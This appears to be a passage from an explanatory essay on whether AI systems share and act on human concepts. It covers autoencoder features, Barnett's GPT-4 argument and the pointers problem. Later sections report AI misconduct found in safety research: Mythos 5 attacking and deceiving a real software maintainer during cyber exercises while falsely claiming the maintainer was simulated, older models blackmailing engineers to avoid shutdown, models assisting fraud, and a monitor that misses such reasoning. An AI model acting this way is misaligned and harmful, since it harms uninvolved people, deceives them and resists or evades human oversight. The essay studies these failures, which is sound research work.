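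Kirchner had not tested the theory's central prediction, that two sets of concepts with good scores will largely agree. One test would be to train two autoencoders from different seeds and compare their scores and concepts. Paulo and Belrose's low figures don't refute the prediction, because they come from comparing features one at a time. The theorem is about groups of concepts, and it implies agreement only when both sets score well.

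### Working with imperfect units

Several of these researchers reply that units don't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but predict the same results. People may not need an explanation to be unique if it lets them predict and control what a network does.

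This is a good reply when people already know which concept they want, as with ripeness in the rotated kitchen. Ghosh and colleagues found that single features identified known concepts about as well after training on 1% of the activations as after training on all of them, even though few of the features recurred. Ontology identification therefore doesn't strictly need uniqueness, at least for concepts that people can label. However, Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than hoped in practical applications.

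The reply is weaker when people want to discover concepts they haven't thought of. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia, and about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone looking for unexpected concepts in a single autoencoder could miss one because of the random seed. Training more autoencoders would help, but each new one reduced the number of unmatched features by less than the one before.

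## Observations of whether AI systems act on the concepts they understand

The most serious objection to the seven-step argument is that it may be unnecessary to search a network for units of meaning, because people can simply talk to it. Current language models discuss strawberries, bottles and happiness fluently, and they usually do what a person means by an instruction. They learned largely from human writing, so they may have learned how words match things as a child does, without anyone first explaining why minds divide the world as they do. On this view, a correspondence has to exist, but nobody needs a theory of concepts to get one.

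Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have in words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning "to draw on human concepts by default". If Claude reasoned in alien concepts, an English description of good character would be much less useful for training it.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) directed a version of this objection at researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother away from a building and does so by throwing her out of it. Soares had used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. OpenAI's GPT-4, released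 in 2023, would usually understand both requests as the speaker intended.

Barnett's claim is about a *human value function*, which rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to supplying one, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether that outcome is good. He doesn't accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would never understand human values. An AI could understand them without giving people such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. It could also supply the function without caring about the answers.

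Barnett paraphrases MIRI as answering that the hard part was always getting an AI to care. Yudkowsky replied to the post similarly, distinguishing what an AI can predict from what it prefers. Barnett notes that MIRI researchers had described both parts as hard. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote an essay about a genie that "knows but doesn't care", which Barnett reads as a warning about an AI that follows a badly written goal exactly, even after it understands what the programmers meant. A better-written goal would reduce that danger.

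Soares asked why it should matter that GPT handles ethical questions about as well as other tasks, if nobody had thought that understanding ethics was the hard part. One good answer is that this ability came early, and a model that can judge outcomes while it is still fairly weak can help people train and check stronger ones. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected AI to master language only just before it matched people at everything else, too late to help with alignment. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such language ability so early.

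Another commenter argued that the problem of the literal-minded genie returns as AI systems get better at searching for ways to satisfy a goal. Suppose a planner considers a million plans, of which 100 are good, and its value function accepts all the good plans but also one in a thousand of the bad ones. It accepts about 1,000 bad plans, so about ten out of every eleven accepted plans are bad. A person who judges a few plans a day would hardly notice such a low error rate. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, but people don't normally apply their judgement to a million plans at once.

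GPT-4 also judges descriptions, so someone has to give it an accurate one. If the AI guarding the vault writes the description, people have the same problem they had with the vault's two reporters.

Barnett's evidence is strong against the idea that programmers must define human concepts by hand, as they did for AIXI-atomic, but it doesn't show how to translate the model an AI plans with into the words it uses to answer questions. This translation would matter less if an AI did all its planning in words that people could read. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

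### Whether having a concept is enough to point at it

In a related dispute, a commenter on Wentworth's essay about the pointers problem objected that Wentworth had combined the problem of concepts that refer to nothing, such as ghosts, with the very different problem of agents that understand a concept but don't care about it. The commenter then imagined four aliens who each need something different before they will act on a human concept.

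| What gets the alien to act on the concept | What would work as a pointer |
|---|---|
| It obeys any command it understands | A precise English phrase |
| People reward and punish it | A few labelled examples |
| Surgeons operate on its brain | The right cluster of neurons |
| People breed it selectively for thousands of years | Thousands of years of supervision |

If a pointer must be enough to make an AI do what people mean, each kind of AI will need a different pointer. The commenter thought "pointer" would then be another name for a whole alignment plan.

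Wentworth replied that a concept's existence in an AI only makes it possible to point to that concept. Someone still has to pick out that concept and nothing else, which is much the same task for all four aliens. The phrase must include everything the alien wouldn't guess, the examples mustn't reward anything unwanted, and the neurons must be the right ones. Getting the alien to act on the concept is a separate problem.

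Another commenter asked whether the brain's reward system meets this standard, since people end up with values anyway. Wentworth answered that even if values can form without such a precise signal, designers still need to know which values they want the finished system to have.

The dispute is partly about how to use a word, but the four aliens help us think about current models because one model can resemble several of them. A model follows instructions, its developers train it on examples, and researchers can change its activations. A word that picks out the right concept when someone asks the model a question might have little effect when the model decides what to do next.

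### A gap between answers and actions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity exercises with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the attempt as serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

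The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in a simulation with no internet access.

1. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona".
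2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with 25 runs for each amount of added information.
4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people.

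These results separate understanding from motivation better than ordinary conversation can. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for finishing its task and loses h points if it harms a real person. If it thinks the probability of harm is p, it goes ahead whenever p × h is less than 10. Three agents might all go ahead at first for different reasons.

| Agent | h | p before the new information | p after | Expected loss after | What it does then |
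|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the person is simulated | 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95 | Stops |
| Cares little about harm | 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.75 | Continues |
| Counts only physical injury as harm | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | Continues |

The last agent has a mismatched concept. If someone asks it in English whether the attack would harm anyone, it might still say yes, because it has learned how people use the word "harm". Its answers and actions would then look just like those of the agent that cares little. Mythos 5 resembled both of these agents more than the one that is only mistaken about the facts.

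However, this comparison assumes that an agent uses the same p to answer questions and to plan, which is doubtful for Mythos 5. The model often said that the maintainer was simulated, and did so more often as the task went on, although the evidence for it had not become stronger. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers, all of which supported this conclusion. One was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

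Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish the task, but they lack the training details needed to confirm this. After investigating similar incidents, Anthropic distinguished biased reasoning about whether the internet was real from recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task. In the example above, biased reasoning lowers p and recklessness lowers h. If both are present, an observer cannot tell from the action or the answer how much each contributed.

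The concept of harm may also not have come up at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared for three of the models. A false belief about whether the maintainer was real may explain more of the behaviour of those three.

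Adding facts from which Mythos 5 could work out that it should stop didn't prevent any attacks. When the summary included all 16 facts and an explicit section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This gives some support for relying on instructions, but only when someone has thought of the action in advance.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 stopped, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 mainly cited harm or the rules of the exercise, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer Claude models had become better aligned or better at recognising tests.

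A more decisive experiment would intervene on whatever represents "this is a real person" while the model is planning. If the plan stayed the same, the model's goals probably wouldn't depend on that concept. Researchers would need a reliable way to find the right unit to run this experiment, so they still need to search for units even when a model converses fluently, at least to explain its failures.

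### Training that carries over to new situations

In earlier tests, AI models faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, an older model, did so up to 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this and also improve behaviour elsewhere. Training directly on similar cases improved the models' scores on these tests but not on separate audits.

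A less direct method worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and trained older Claude models to give the user thoughtful advice. Although the AI itself faced no dilemma in these conversations, the training reduced the models' misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

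We would expect this result if a model used the same concepts to advise people and to choose its own actions, and the training strengthened the connection between those concepts and its choices. A model can more easily learn a different rule from examples that closely resemble the test, because they fit "don't betray people" and "don't betray people in stories like this one" equally well, much as green emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". But the result doesn't establish this explanation, because advice training might instead have made the models more cautious in general, without giving them a concept of betrayal that matches ours.

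Success of this kind doesn't seem typical. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

Narrow training effects have at least two explanations that bear on ontology identification. A model might have one concept of harm that influences its actions only in some contexts, or it might have several partly separate concepts that share an English name. Only the second is a failure of matching. The advice experiment slightly favours the first explanation, because a change made in one context affected a very different one.

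Lindsey's team used to concentrate on breaking networks down into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to investigating misbehaviour, monitoring thoughts that models don't put into words, and studying how training generalises. Lindsey explains the change mainly by the needs of current safety work, but it also suggests that models' fluent use of human concepts hasn't removed the practical need to look inside them.

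### Honesty as a harder case than strawberries

Work on the theory of natural latents mostly uses examples such as gases, dogs and trees. *A Test Suite for Concepts* objects that the theory's developers rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, though these are much closer to what people want from AI. One commenter proposed adding honesty and asked whether an ant trap is dishonest, since it makes ants believe the poison they are carrying home is food. If people apply honesty only to those they deal with on roughly equal terms, an AI could learn the concept perfectly and still see nothing dishonest about deceiving people.

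The commenter hesitated to call an ambush in war dishonest, but thought it clearly dishonest to wave a white flag and then attack, because both sides benefit from being able to surrender. Another commenter replied that "dishonest" carries a judgement, like "pest", so people who disagree about whether a deception was justified will also disagree about whether to call it dishonest. Developers may also want a stricter concept of honesty than the ordinary one. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should avoid even white lies, which many people think an honest person may tell.

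The Mythos 5 incident shows why these boundaries matter. The model deceived a maintainer and falsely claimed that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If the maintainer had been a character in an exercise, deceiving them might have been no more dishonest than bluffing at poker, so the false claim affected whether honesty seemed to apply at all.

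Wanting an AI to be honest is also different from wanting it to expose other people's dishonesty. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that assisted fraud and models that coached whistleblowers, and counts both as alignment failures. Assisting fraud helps deceive people, whereas a whistleblower usually reveals something others have hidden. An AI that tried to promote honesty everywhere could therefore pass a test about fraud and still do things its developers didn't want.

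Condensation shows why honesty is hard to detect. Suppose a guard believes half the time that the diamond is safe and half the time that it is gone, and lies half the time whatever they believe. Neither the guard's statement nor their belief alone then gives any information about whether they are lying. An observer needs to know both, just as they need to know the positions of both switches to work out whether the staircase lamp is on. People can read an AI's statement, but its belief is a latent variable inside the network.

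Honesty is easier to measure over many statements. If people can check 100 of the guard's statements against what the guard believed, any 50 of them give a good estimate of how often the guard lies. But people can usually check only statements about things they can find out for themselves, and the vault's two reporters give identical answers about those things.

A mistake about honesty would also undermine the methods for finding other mistakes, because Barnett's value function, AISI's questions and the vault's reporter all depend on what an AI says. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can fail even if the reasoning isn't a deliberate lie. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.
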